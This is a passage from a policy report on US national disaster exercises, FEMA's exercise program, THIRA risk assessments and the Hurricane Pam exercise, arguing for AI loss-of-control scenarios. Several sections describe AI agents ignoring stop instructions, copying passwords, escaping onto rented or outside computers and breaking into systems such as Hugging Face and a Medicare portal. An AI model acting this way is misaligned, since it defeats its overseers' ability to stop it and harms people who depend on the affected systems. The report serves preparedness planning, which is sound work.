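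Participating agencies also supplied most of the evaluators, more than 650 of them in 2007. These evaluators knew their agencies' procedures but were judging colleagues. Some received their assignments so late that they trained only the day before and never saw the list of events. The contractor's analysts then reconstructed what had happened. The inspector general assessed how well DHS organised the exercise, not how well participants performed, and the intelligence agencies would not let the inspectors into their debriefings.

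The public saw the exercises but little of the analysis. FEMA's announcement, *TOPOFF 2* (2003), gave that exercise's starting date, and reporters watched the 2005 exercise. The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, now lists the full report on the 2003 exercise, which is 437 pages long and dated 30 September 2003. Lieberman wrote that November to demand its release, and in December the government published a summary of about 13 pages. DHS restricted all the full reports to official use and lent them to a limited number of agencies, so a fire chief in a state that had never hosted an exercise would have had trouble learning from them. Officials passed the full report on the 2007 exercise from office to office for approval, and the participating agencies still had not received it in March 2009, 17 months after the exercise.

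FEMA's National Level Exercises replaced TOPOFF, which no one seems to have cancelled. After Hurricane Katrina, the White House put exercises for all kinds of disaster under one National Exercise Program, which it set up in 2006, and the 2007 TOPOFF exercise ran under it. The program's 2007 plan acknowledged "exercise fatigue", made worse when exercises led to no visible improvement. The inspectors were still making recommendations for future TOPOFF exercises in April 2009, but there was never a fifth.

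## The US National Exercise Program since 2006

Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, four months after the third TOPOFF exercise. The government's poor response led Congress to pass the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act in October 2006. The act made national exercises a legal duty, and FEMA's administrator must hold them "periodically, but not less than biennially", as FEMA quotes the act.

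Earlier mandates were weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, traces them back to 1988, when an executive order set up an exercise program under FEMA but did not require exercises of national scope. A 1996 act required annual exercises on chemical and biological weapons, but only for five years. President George W. Bush's 2003 directive on preparedness called for a multi-year exercise plan but did not set how often exercises should be held.

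The 2006 act requires FEMA to test how well governments can detect, disrupt and prevent catastrophic terrorism, especially attacks with weapons of mass destruction. It must also test how well they respond to and recover from "catastrophic incidents", which need not involve terrorism. If an AI system escaped control and no terrorist was involved, the response requirement would apply, but on a plain reading the prevention requirement would not. FEMA could therefore meet its duty with an AI exercise that started after the damage and never rehearsed the decisions that might have stopped the system. Both requirements are about testing governments, so a frontier developer would take part as a partner.

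In 2007, the White House set up a program to carry out the duty. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) describes its four tiers. Each year, the top tier consisted of one National Level Exercise, with federal and local responders in the field, and four Principal Level Exercises, in which senior officials such as deputy secretaries discussed an emerging issue. Individual departments led the second tier, which was limited to three exercises a year. The lower two tiers covered other federal, state and local exercises, which federal agencies could choose to join.

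Nine departments and agencies signed the plan, but FEMA could not make them follow it. FEMA can attach conditions to the grants it gives states, but it has no similar power over the Pentagon or the FBI. When GAO criticised FEMA in 2009 for other agencies' lapses, DHS objected that FEMA could not compel them to comply. GAO accepted that FEMA's authority was mostly to coordinate and support, but thought the act still made FEMA responsible for building a sense of accountability among the other agencies.

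### How the White House sets the priorities

FEMA administers the exercises without choosing their focus. The Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials at the White House, sets priorities for each cycle of the program. FEMA's *2023–2026 Principals' Exercise Priorities* (2023) adds that the FEMA administrator approves them. Cycles used to last two years, and the one for 2019–2020 had nine priorities. The current cycle lasts four years and has six, which FEMA's *Principals' Exercise Priorities* gives in full:

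- Climate resilience and adaptation
- Complex incident coordination
- Critical infrastructure cybersecurity
- Public health emergencies
- Supply chain resilience
- Recovery

None of the six priorities, listed in June 2023, mentions AI, but two could accommodate an AI scenario. An AI agent that broke into a water company would fit under cybersecurity. Complex incident coordination is broader, covering any incident that severely disrupts the population, the economy or the government, even without a presidential disaster declaration. That provision could matter for AI because damage by a computer system may, like the simulated plague of 2003, fall outside FEMA's reading of a major disaster.

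The cycle ends in 2026, so the committee's next list is the obvious place to add AI. States don't have to wait for that list, because they can ask FEMA each year for help with their own exercises. FEMA encourages them to choose a topic from the list but does not require it, so a governor could apply for help with a tabletop exercise on AI loss of control. Whether FEMA helped would depend on its resources and the strength of the application, according to its *National Exercise Program*, a booklet on the 2021–2022 cycle.

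### Scenarios since the end of TOPOFF

The TOPOFF exercises became "Tier 1 National Level Exercises" in 2009. After President Obama issued a new preparedness directive in 2011, FEMA called them Capstone Exercises, and in 2018 it went back to the name National Level Exercises. The Congressional Research Service describes scenarios only for exercises from 2014 on.

| Year | Scenario | Note |
|---|---|---|
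| 2014 | Earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest | Marked 50 years since the great Alaska earthquake |
| 2016 | International threats that require a response at home | Five separate exercises |
| 2018 | Major hurricane on the mid-Atlantic coast | Drew on Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria |
| 2020 | Cybersecurity | FEMA cancelled most of it because of COVID-19 |
| 2022 | Earthquake on the Cascadia fault in the Pacific Northwest | Aftershocks, tsunamis and a major oil spill |
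| 2024 | Hurricane in Hawaii | Cyberattacks in Guam; first objective on climate change |
| 2026 | Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Began in April, to conclude in 2027 |

The Congressional Research Service describes the scenarios as alternating between adversaries and natural disasters. The 2020 exercise was due to feature an adversary, but FEMA cancelled it because the staff who would have run it were needed for the pandemic response. The next two exercises both centred on natural disasters. FEMA therefore last completed an exercise about a human adversary in 2016, and the gap will be about eleven years by the time the current exercise concludes. When a biennial program alternates between two kinds of scenario, it covers each kind only every four years, and one cancellation can double that interval.

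The cancellation also shows a weakness that an AI program would share if it relied on the same people. FEMA's staff must put real disasters ahead of exercises, and nobody could reasonably have asked them to rehearse a cyberattack in the spring of 2020. But the country then went four years, from 2018 to 2022, without a complete National Level Exercise, twice the interval set by law.

Guam's part in the 2024 exercise shows a cheaper way to introduce a new hazard. The main event was a hurricane that damaged Honolulu's harbour, and simulated cyberattacks made the resulting shortages worse. FEMA's planners could add an AI failure to a hurricane in the same way, for instance by having a logistics agent reroute relief shipments and ignore instructions to stop. This would reach state officials and relief workers who would never attend an exercise on AI. But players busy with a hurricane would probably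 treat the agent as one more broken system and work around it, so the exercise would reveal little about how to regain control.

Adding anything takes time, though. FEMA's *NED News* (2023), the newsletter of its exercise division, shows that staff were already preparing the 2024 exercise in January 2023.

### The 2026 exercise

In the scenario for National Level Exercise 2026, a transnational terrorist organisation facilitates cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure. The exercise has several parts, which normally lead up to a full-scale exercise with thousands of players. It focuses on consequence management, which means dealing with the effects of an attack, such as a power cut, rather than catching the attackers or repairing the networks they attacked.

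The players include the state of Colorado, FEMA's regional office, federal agencies and the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned electricity companies. Planners want to see whether the federal government can coordinate its agencies, keep an accurate picture of events and manage resources during a cyber incident. They also want to test how participants share information and what they tell the public, and to promote good security practice.

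Much of this would carry over to an AI emergency. If Denver loses power, hospitals need generators and the governor has to explain the outage on television, whatever the cause. Players would also practise coordination between an electricity company and a federal agency, which they would also use in an AI incident.

The cause matters more when officials have to decide how to end the incident. Terrorists intend the damage, so the government can treat them as enemies from the start. In the Hugging Face intrusion, only OpenAI could shut the agents down, and it first had to discover that they were its own. An AI version of the Colorado scenario would need a developer among the players and an inject in which the developer learns that the attacker may be its own system. The Congressional Research Service mentions no AI company among the participants. The exercise started three months before the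 Hugging Face intrusion, so its initial plans could not have drawn on that incident, but it runs into 2027 and may still have room for a new inject.

### Tracking what the exercises find

The 2006 act requires FEMA to track corrective actions and analyse long-term trends. The program's 2007 plan added a requirement that reports on top-tier exercises appear within six months, even if participants still disagree about the findings. The report on the last TOPOFF exercise was long delayed and missed this deadline. FEMA officials told GAO that one reason for the delay was that report writers may face internal pressure not to identify weaknesses.

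GAO also examined four reports by the Homeland Security Council, a White House body, on Principal Level Exercises. Three fell short of the program's rules, one because it remained a draft and two because they did not identify who was responsible for corrections. After a February 2008 exercise on pandemic influenza, for example, the council found that agencies still struggled to combine policy with public communication. It recommended that an interagency group address the problem but did not name a department or official to make sure this happened. The council also did not check whether agencies had made the corrections. FEMA had a database for this purpose, but the plan said only that agencies "may" use it.

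States did little better. GAO visited six and collected 44 after-action reports. Fifteen had an improvement plan, and only three, all from the same state, were filed in the correct part of FEMA's database. Only one of the six states had a program to track corrections. Officials in one state said they hold many exercises and tend to put the next one ahead of the corrections from the last. Six states are not a representative sample, but the explanation is plausible anywhere, because an exercise calendar sets a date for the next exercise and not for fixing the problems found in the last one.

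FEMA responded with a series of new rules. The web page for GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) records what happened to each recommendation. FEMA sent agencies a draft report on the 2010 exercise within 60 days, and after the 2011 exercise it presented the critical findings to a White House group within 14 days. A plan issued in June 2012 required agencies to track all federal corrective actions from the program's exercises in FEMA's database, unless secrecy rules prevented it. In 2013 FEMA extended the database to lessons from real incidents. FEMA rejected a recommendation to check more closely whether states that took its grants followed HSEEP. It said the emphasis on compliance had made the method burdensome.

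GAO marked most of the recommendations as implemented. It counted the database recommendation as implemented because the new plan contained the requirement, which is weaker evidence than checking whether agencies were using the database.

There is reason to doubt that they were. GAO's *National Preparedness* (May 2020) found that FEMA had no formal mechanism for tracking corrective actions after disasters and had completed reviews of only 29 percent of the disasters from 2017 through 2019. The audit covered real disasters, so it does not prove that agencies had stopped tracking exercise findings. But the 2013 rule was supposed to put lessons from real disasters into the same database, and seven years later it evidently had not produced a working system.

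FEMA tried again in January 2022, when it issued guidance under its Continuous Improvement Program on which disasters to review first, how quickly to finish the reviews and how to share the reports. In June it launched the Issue Resolution System, a database where staff record problems and track them until someone fixes them. GAO closed these recommendations too, saying the system should work "if fully utilized". FEMA officials described the system to GAO as the official record for reviews of major declared disasters, and GAO's account does not mention exercises. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless cites both measures when it discusses what happens to the results of National Level Exercises, and warns that the benefits may be lost without more accountability.

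Evaluation remains largely internal. Under the 2012 plan, the organisation that sponsors an exercise also evaluates it, using methods that White House staff approve for the whole cycle. This allows some comparison between exercises, which HSEEP alone does not. GAO audits whether FEMA follows up but does not rate the players' performance.

Outsiders cannot do the rating themselves because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the results of recent exercises are not public. The government did publish a short summary after the 2003 TOPOFF exercise. Secrecy now prevents useful comparisons. FEMA simulated an earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest in both 2014 and 2022, and a reader with both reports could see which problems had gone away in eight years.

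The findings may not even reach other parts of the government. The Department of Energy and the Department of Health and Human Services hold their own large exercises with states and companies, and no rule requires them to coordinate these with FEMA's or combine the results. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require both, along with a report after each exercise. DHS has a similar overlap among its own agencies. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, holds a national exercise called Cyber Storm every two years. The tenth took place in 2026, the year FEMA began its own exercise on cyberattacks. HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* lists AI risks among the new threats to infrastructure that form the background to the exercise. If FEMA, CISA and the Energy Department each added an AI scenario, electricity companies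 could end up rehearsing three different ways to report the same incident.

### A smaller FEMA

Since January 2025 the program has also operated under an administration that wants a much smaller FEMA. About 4,300 employees, some 17 percent of the workforce, left in the year to September 2025, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). That was 55 percent more than left the year before. Another 2,545 left between October 2025 and mid-May 2026, while FEMA hired 134. Losses were heaviest among senior executives. FEMA usually has just under 100 of them, and 58 left in less than a year, compared with the usual 13 or so.

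In May 2025 FEMA withdrew its strategic plan for 2022–2026, which a memo described as unconnected to the White House's priorities, and by July 2026 it had not issued another. Four acting heads have run the agency since January 2025. FEMA's own offices recommended keeping about 23,000 people, but the plan that went to DHS in December 2025 proposed 11,383. GAO found no sign that the lower figure was based on an analysis of what FEMA has to do.

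Some of the changes affect exercises directly. The 2006 act requires FEMA to consult its National Advisory Council when it sets up the exercise program, and President Trump dismissed all the council's members in early 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). In February 2026 FEMA suspended all national training that did not directly support the football World Cup. Since April 2025, nearly every full-time employee has had to hold a role in disaster response, so exercise planners presumably have to leave their usual work when a large hurricane arrives.

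National Level Exercise 2026 still opened in April, during the hiring freeze and without a confirmed administrator. A voluntary program would probably not have gone ahead in those conditions. This is the best evidence that a legal mandate protects an exercise program from political change, but it is limited. An agency can satisfy a law about frequency with a smaller or easier exercise, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the results are unpublished. GAO's figures cover the whole agency and do not show how many people still work on exercises. The scenario also suited the new administration. FEMA links the 2026 exercise to current presidential memorandums, and the 2024 climate objective is not among the aims the Congressional Research Service describes.

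Exercises let states and the federal government practise their roles in a disaster, but the federal role is in doubt, and more exercise staff would not solve that problem. State officials said it was difficult to plan without clear guidance about FEMA's future role, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025). Colorado may spend a year practising with a federal partner whose duties change soon afterwards. A council the President appointed to review FEMA published its recommendations in May 2026, but many of them need new laws or regulations.

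DHS has accepted GAO's recommendation that FEMA write a new strategic plan, but told GAO that FEMA would not start until the Senate confirms an administrator. The President nominated Cameron Hamilton on 11 May, and the Senate had not confirmed him as of July.

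## From fifteen planning scenarios to THIRA, and where AI fits

The White House committee that sets FEMA's exercise priorities names broad subjects, such as cybersecurity, so someone still has to decide which disaster to prepare for and how severe it would be. In the mid-2000s, federal agencies made these decisions for the whole country in the *National Planning Scenarios* (2006), a list of 15 disasters. The organisers of the later TOPOFF exercises worked from this list, and the plague, mustard gas and radiological bombs they simulated in 2005 and 2007 all match entries on it.

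| Type | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Nuclear or radiological attack | Ten-kiloton nuclear bomb; device that scatters radioactive material |
| Biological attack | Anthrax; plague; contaminated food; foot-and-mouth disease in livestock |
| Chemical attack | Blister agent, such as mustard gas; toxic industrial chemicals; nerve agent; exploding chlorine tank |
| Other attack | Bombs made from improvised explosives; cyberattack |
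| Natural disaster | Pandemic influenza; major earthquake; major hurricane |

Twelve of the fifteen scenarios are deliberate attacks, and the other three are natural. The planners wanted the smallest number of credible scenarios that would still show the full range of help the country might need, so they knowingly left out others, including industrial and transport accidents, more common kinds of natural disaster, and accidents at nuclear power plants. They said they excluded nuclear plants because federal rules already required thorough emergency planning at each one, and because planners would learn little about other facilities from a plant accident.

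Dangerous chemicals appear on the list four times, but always because terrorists release them. The list therefore has no technological accidents, the category where AI loss of control would most naturally belong. DHS wrote background material on a fictional terrorist enemy, the "Universal Adversary", so that police and intelligence agencies could practise preventing the attacks. In a loss-of-control incident, there may be no enemy to investigate, and the people who know most about the cause may be the ones asking for help.

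### What a fixed list gave planners, and what it cost

All fifteen scenarios follow the same outline, from geography and weather to deaths, property damage and lost services. Most have no fixed location. The planners calculated the effects of the nuclear bomb for Washington, DC, for example, but included enough detail for other large cities to adapt the scenario. The scenarios were to be the basis for exercises in the National Exercise Program. The planners explained that agencies needed a common set because two agencies that rehearse the same kind of attack with very different consequences will reach very different conclusions about what they need.

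The list also led to national standards. A federal graphic on President Bush's preparedness directive, *HSPD-8* (2005), shows how officials used the scenarios to work out the tasks responders would have to perform, then described the capabilities that federal, state, local and tribal bodies should develop. A city could compare itself with that description even if it had never had an anthrax attack.

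When everyone plans from the same assumptions, everyone shares the mistakes in them. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) lists 87,000 deaths and 300,000 hospitalizations for the influenza pandemic scenario. An article that Domestic Preparedness, a journal for emergency planners, received at the end of 2019 called the scenario's assumptions about lethality, absent workers and public order "irresponsibly optimistic" and noted that experts' estimates ran to millions of deaths. COVID-19 then killed more than a million people in the United States. It was a different virus, and a planning figure is not a forecast, but any state that had sized its hospital plans to the standard scenario would have been short of beds.

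Limits in the planners' software also affected some figures. Their estimate of casualties from fallout assumes that nobody evacuates or takes shelter for 96 hours, because the software could not track people who moved. The planners warned that this assumption was not advice, but an exercise that used the figure unchanged would show no benefit from a good evacuation order.

Local risks received less attention than they might have. The planners expressly allowed agencies to write additional scenarios, but a county that floods every spring would have had to write its own flood scenario, while a detailed nerve gas scenario was already available. Many agencies probably used the ready-made scenario, though the size of the effect is hard to establish.

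### Core capabilities

President Obama's 2011 directive on preparedness shifted the emphasis from particular disasters to what a country must be able to do in any disaster. It required a National Preparedness Goal, which now contains 32 core capabilities in five mission areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. For instance, search and rescue is part of response, and housing is part of recovery. Three capabilities (planning, operational coordination, and public information and warning) apply to all five areas.

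Officials had already derived capabilities from the fifteen scenarios, so the idea was not entirely new. The larger change was that each community would now choose its own scenarios, through the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). FEMA issued the first instructions in April 2012. The second edition, *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201* (2013), added an estimate of the resources a community would need. The third, *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) and Stakeholder Preparedness Review* (2018), covers both the THIRA and the assessment of gaps that follows it.

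### How a THIRA works

A community completes a THIRA every three years, in three steps. It first lists the threats and hazards that could affect it, and this list is meant to be short. Bay Area UASI, which manages federal security grants around San Francisco, explains that a threat belongs in a THIRA only if it would strain at least one core capability more than any other incident would. For example, if an earthquake would fill hospitals more than a gas explosion would, the explosion does not qualify on the basis of hospital demand.

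In the second step, the community describes the context, such as when and where the disaster strikes, and estimates its impact. Since 2018, FEMA has supplied standard impact categories, such as the number of people who need shelter and the number of customers without power, so communities planning for different disasters all estimate the same things.

In the third step, the community sets capability targets by filling in the numbers in sentences that FEMA supplies. *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix* (2019), which FEMA sent to states and cities, contains 39 such sentences. The one for search and rescue has blanks for a number of people and a time limit, so a city might commit to rescuing 400 people within 72 hours.

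The community then compares its targets with its current capabilities in an annual Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR). State of Oklahoma's *Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)* describes this as a self-assessment that jurisdictions submit to FEMA by 31 December. They record which capabilities they built, kept or lost during the year. They also classify each gap as a matter of planning, organisation, equipment, training or exercises, and state how they intend to close it. If the city can rescue only 250 people in 72 hours, it might report a gap of 150 and attribute it to a shortage of boats.

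This gives exercise planners a source for the targets on their evaluation forms. For 2020, FEMA added nine yes-or-no questions, including whether communities used their THIRA targets to judge performance when they exercised a plan. A city that did so could no longer set an easy target on the day of the exercise, although it had still chosen its own THIRA targets.

FEMA has also completed a THIRA for the whole country. For the 2019 edition, FEMA (2020) compiled a list of 59 threats and hazards from government plans and academic studies, and specialists helped narrow it to the nine that would most strain the nation. The national targets cover companies and charities as well as governments.

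### The status of THIRA in 2026

THIRA has so far survived the upheaval at FEMA. In February 2026 the agency announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it intended to extend the reporting forms without change. The 2006 Post-Katrina act and a 2007 amendment require annual reports on preparedness, and FEMA applies this requirement to the 256 states, territories, urban areas and tribes that receive its preparedness grants. FEMA estimates that the work takes 88,779 hours a year, or about 347 hours per recipient, some eleven times its estimate for each response on its HSEEP forms. It puts the cost at $5.6 million in staff time and $18.6 million in operation and maintenance.

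The grants also continue. In June, FEMA (2026) offered more than $1.5 billion through seven preparedness programs. Most states will presumably keep filing as long as they want the money. After its recent staff losses, FEMA is less certain to have enough people to make good use of 256 reports.

### An invented THIRA entry for AI

An AI incident would have trouble getting through THIRA's first step. It would probably not leave more people homeless than an earthquake or more customers without electricity than an ice storm, so a state that followed the rule strictly might leave AI out. Operational coordination is the capability most likely to get AI included, because an AI incident could involve an unusual number of organisations, including many companies that state officials have never dealt with.

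The state must also choose how severe to make the incident. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for events of national significance. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as their example. Bounded loss of control suits a THIRA best, because most deviations would be too small to strain a state and no response capability would help after strict loss of control.

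The following entry is invented, including every number, for a fictional state of six million people.

> **Context:** At 9 a.m. on a weekday in January, AI agents running on one developer's model start ignoring instructions to stop. Hospitals, water companies and county offices in the state use the same model to order supplies and schedule staff. Some of the agents have copied passwords and are running on rented computers that nobody has located. They change pump settings at two water companies. At 3 p.m. the developer, whose offices are in another state, switches the model off for every customer and informs the governor. **Impact:** Forty counties and 85 partner organisations respond. The incident affects 1.2 million people, cuts off water to 90,000 customers and leaves 35 hospitals and clinics without their scheduling system. Nobody needs shelter.

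The state's worst winter storm would involve 60 partner organisations, so it qualifies under operational coordination. Officials then fill in FEMA's standard targets (shortened here) and assess the gaps.

| Core capability | Target | Present capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational coordination | Within 4 hours, set up a joint command across 40 counties and 85 partners, and maintain it for 14 days | 60 partners | 25 partners, including the developer and cloud companies |
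| Public information and warning | Within 2 hours, give 1.2 million people reliable instructions, including 60,000 with limited English | 1 million people | 200,000 people |
| Situational assessment | Within 3 hours, and every 6 hours after that, brief leaders and 85 partners | 60 partners | 25 partners |
| Cybersecurity | Every 12 months, review and update cyber incident plans for 220 critical facilities | 200 facilities | 20 facilities |
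| Infrastructure systems | Within 24 hours, restore water to 90,000 customers | 90,000 customers | None |

The entry would show the state that it lacks telephone numbers for the companies that matter most, a problem officials could fix in a week. It would also give exercise planners a scenario and a set of targets.

But the state could meet every target while the agents were still running. The two-hour limit for warning the public starts when officials receive notice, and the governor in this scenario learns of the trouble six hours after it begins. In the Medicare case, a fast public warning on the 84th day would have met the target. The cybersecurity target is even weaker because, according to FEMA's guidance, it measures whether each facility's chosen reviewers have kept its plan up to date. A facility can meet that target and still be unable to keep an intruder out.

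### What the core capabilities leave out

Four functions that people would need in a loss-of-control incident have no standard target in the 2019 matrix.

Someone has to decide whether a model is out of control, but FEMA's targets generally start after an incident has happened. The nearest one, for forensics and attribution, applies to a "suspected terrorist attack" and begins with a call to counterterrorism officers. The decision would be hard even with a target, because definitions of loss of control differ. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which loss of control occurs when a system operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. By that definition, an official could have declared loss of control at OpenAI in May 2026, when agents were reaching the internet without permission. Under the international report's stricter definition,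 the same official would probably not have declared it even in July.

Responders also have to find every running copy of a dangerous program. FEMA's targets cover people who need rescue or screening and sites that leak hazardous material, but not computers that may be running such a program. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI took six extra days to find the last copy inside its own systems, where it could search freely. A state searching rented computers abroad would have a much harder time.

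The third function is cutting off an AI system's computing power. FEMA's interdiction and disruption target covers suspects and contraband, and state officials meet it by contacting counterterrorism officers and assigning staff to help them. In practice, the developer or cloud company would have to cut off the computing power, and a governor may have no authority to order them to. Proposals for containing an AI system are mostly directed at those companies.

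The fourth is withdrawing a service that other people depend on. The infrastructure targets measure how quickly a community restores water, wastewater, communications and power. In the invented entry, the developer ends part of the danger by switching off a tool that 35 hospitals use, so the response also causes harm. The closest familiar emergency measure is probably an evacuation order, which disrupts thousands of lives to prevent something worse. A state could write its own target for this, such as having all 35 hospitals schedule staff by hand for three days.

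Communities report on the standard targets, so where a function has no target, they report no gap and nobody asks for money to fill it. This is true even though the names of the core capabilities can fairly be read to cover all of these functions. Operational coordination might include agreeing on who declares an emergency, and cybersecurity, read generously, might include finding copies. FEMA could add targets for AI without changing the list of 32 capabilities, as it added 14 targets for prevention, protection and mitigation in 2019.

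### Whose THIRA would it be?

THIRA also assumes that a disaster happens in a particular place. FEMA told communities that the standard targets cover activities inside their geographic boundary, such as a state line, and that a community without a clear boundary should use its best judgment. This works for a hurricane. But when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, the company was in San Francisco and the data belonged to the Australian government. The Bay Area's THIRA covers the city where the company has its headquarters, but nobody there lost anything, and Australia does not complete THIRAs.

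The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face were even less tied to one place. They were separate runs of a model on a company's computers, and their target served developers worldwide, so no mayor could have said the incident was happening in her city. Yet the 256 bodies that report to FEMA are all state, local or tribal governments, and frontier developers do not report.

States would still use their THIRAs to assess local consequences, because a water failure happens in a particular town whatever caused it. The national THIRA would suit the incident as a whole better, since it isn't limited to one state and already takes private companies into account. It also started from 59 candidates, so there is room for another. But it would describe what the country needs without requiring any developer to meet those needs.

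### Finding scenarios inside the system

Both the fifteen scenarios and THIRA start from a disaster that people can picture, but few people outside AI companies can picture how a developer would lose control of a model. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in other fields, depends less on imagination. Analysts describe a system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give commands and receive feedback, and look for ways those commands could lead to harm even if no part breaks.

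Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what information comes back. For each command, they ask what would make its use or absence unsafe. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out why each error might happen, and each explanation becomes a scenario.

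An on-call engineer might give the command "pause this test run". One unsafe case is that the engineer does not give it when agents are escaping, possibly because the alert looks like a normal side effect of a hacking test. An analyst could have written this down without knowing anything about message boards or Hugging Face, and it is close to what happened at OpenAI on 27 June. Exercise planners can test the decision to pause and use the alert as the inject.

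In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary frontier AI company, based on public documents, whose staff use AI agents to write code. With STPA they identified six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do, so they require safeguards to keep pace with the model's capabilities at all times. An exercise could test this by telling players, halfway through, that the model is much better at hacking than they thought.

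Carlucci and colleagues found the most serious gaps with a companion method that checks whether a published plan is complete. The public documents describe monitoring, access controls and code review in some detail, but do not name who has the authority to pause or restrict a model, or who reports incidents. They name a role that can expand a model's deployment but none that can reduce it. The researchers add that companies may have assigned these jobs internally without saying so publicly. A tabletop exercise could find out in minutes by asking the players who will order the pause and seeing whether nobody answers or two people do.

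They also explain why they did not rank scenarios by probability. Analysts have no established way to break loss of control into steps they could quantify, no catastrophic cases to count, and no mature test of how prone models are to cause one. Fault trees, which trace an accident back to broken parts, suit the problem poorly because control might be lost gradually, without any single failure.

STPA has its own weaknesses as a source of scenarios. It depends on judgment, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly find different hazards. A regulator could not expect two developers' lists to match, and having a shared list was the main advantage of the fifteen scenarios. The method also works best with details of a company's internal controls that outsiders do not have.

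Their analysis covers only the company, and they treat harm to society as a matter for a larger system. A state's THIRA begins roughly where their analysis ends, when the water stops or the hospitals lose their schedules. An exercise could therefore take its opening from a developer's STPA and its later injects from the THIRAs of the places affected. In the invented entry, the first part would run from the agents' first refusal at 9 a.m. to the developer's call to the governor at 3 p.m. Planners would have to write that call themselves, since neither analysis covers it.

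## The Hurricane Pam exercise and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina, federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan their response to a very similar disaster, a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans. Planners can rarely compare an exercise with a real event so soon afterwards.

### Five years of requests

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees that trap floodwater once it gets over them. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for the city but turned away at the last moment. The next year Louisiana's emergency office met with FEMA, the Army Corps of Engineers and the parishes (Louisiana's counties) to consider what would have happened if Georges had hit the city.

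Louisiana asked FEMA for planning money in August 2000 and got no answer at the time, according to the "Hurricane Pam" chapter of *A Nation Still Unprepared*, the Senate's report on Katrina. A new FEMA director visited in 2001, was surprised to find no federal plan for such a storm, and supported the idea. FEMA paid a contractor $97,000 that October to gather data on the threat. But it moved staff to homeland security after the September 11 attacks, and in January 2002 headquarters told the state there would be no more money.

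The project revived briefly and stopped again. Sean Fontenot, the state's former chief planner, later told senators that General John Gordon, a White House adviser, heard a briefing in New Orleans in November 2003 and was "astonished" that nobody had completed a plan (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, record of a hearing on the exercise, 2006). FEMA found money in March 2004, but the state had to spend it by the end of September.

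That left 53 days to prepare an exercise that would normally take six months to a year, because the organisers wanted to finish before the worst of the hurricane season. Louisiana had proposed 14 topics, but it dropped six, including evacuation before the storm, because FEMA thought the full list too expensive. FEMA officials said that earlier studies and plans had already covered evacuation, while hardly anyone had planned for the days after landfall. Accounts differ on how much of the exercise still covered the period before landfall; the head of the company that ran it testified that three of its eight days did. By late August 2005 FEMA had committed more than $1.5 million to the exercise and its follow-up.

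### The fictional storm

The planners wanted to show that a hurricane did not have to be the strongest kind to be catastrophic. Fontenot asked for a slow-moving Category 3 storm, the middle of the five-step scale, that would push water over the levees. The National Weather Service worked out the storm's track, and FEMA's contractor, the Baton Rouge company IEM, then calculated the damage in each parish. Local emergency managers checked some of the figures and could adjust them, because participants who doubt the figures tend to spend their time arguing about them.

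The Pam scenario had winds of 120 miles an hour, up to 20 inches of rain and 10 to 20 feet of water over most of New Orleans. Between 200,000 and 300,000 people needed evacuation after landfall. Hospitals filled up, and their generators ran out of fuel or failed before anyone could move the patients. IEM estimated 61,290 deaths, though the Senate report gives 67,000.

### A workshop for writing plans

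More than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes and five volunteer organisations took part from 16 to 23 July. No rescue crews deployed, and evaluators did not score anyone. The participants had their own emergency plans but no joint plan for a disaster that would overwhelm all of them, so they came to write one.

Emergency managers usually write a plan, train people to use it and then test it in an exercise. Madhu Beriwal, IEM's president, told the senators that this cycle takes two and a half to four and a half years. The organisers of Pam reversed the order and used the exercise to write the plan. Fontenot disagreed at first, but changed his mind when he heard that the people who would carry out the plan would write it, using detailed figures.

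Six rooms worked on the same subjects all week, such as search and rescue or sheltering, while three others took a new subject each day. In every room a facilitator kept the group on task, a recorder took notes, and one federal and one state official reported to the exercise's leaders each day. Fontenot would have counted a plan that was 70 percent complete as a success. Two weeks later IEM produced a 120-page draft, the *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Functional Plan* (2004), with a notice that it was unedited and for reference only.

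This approach could suit exercises on AI loss of control, but it produces only a draft, which someone still has to finish.

### From the draft to the storm

The organisers postponed a second session, scheduled for September 2004, because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel, about one percent of what it eventually committed to the project. The Senate report also blames Louisiana, which could have paid for the travel itself. Witnesses at the hearing described a November 2004 workshop on shelter, housing and medical care, which the report does not count among the follow-up sessions.

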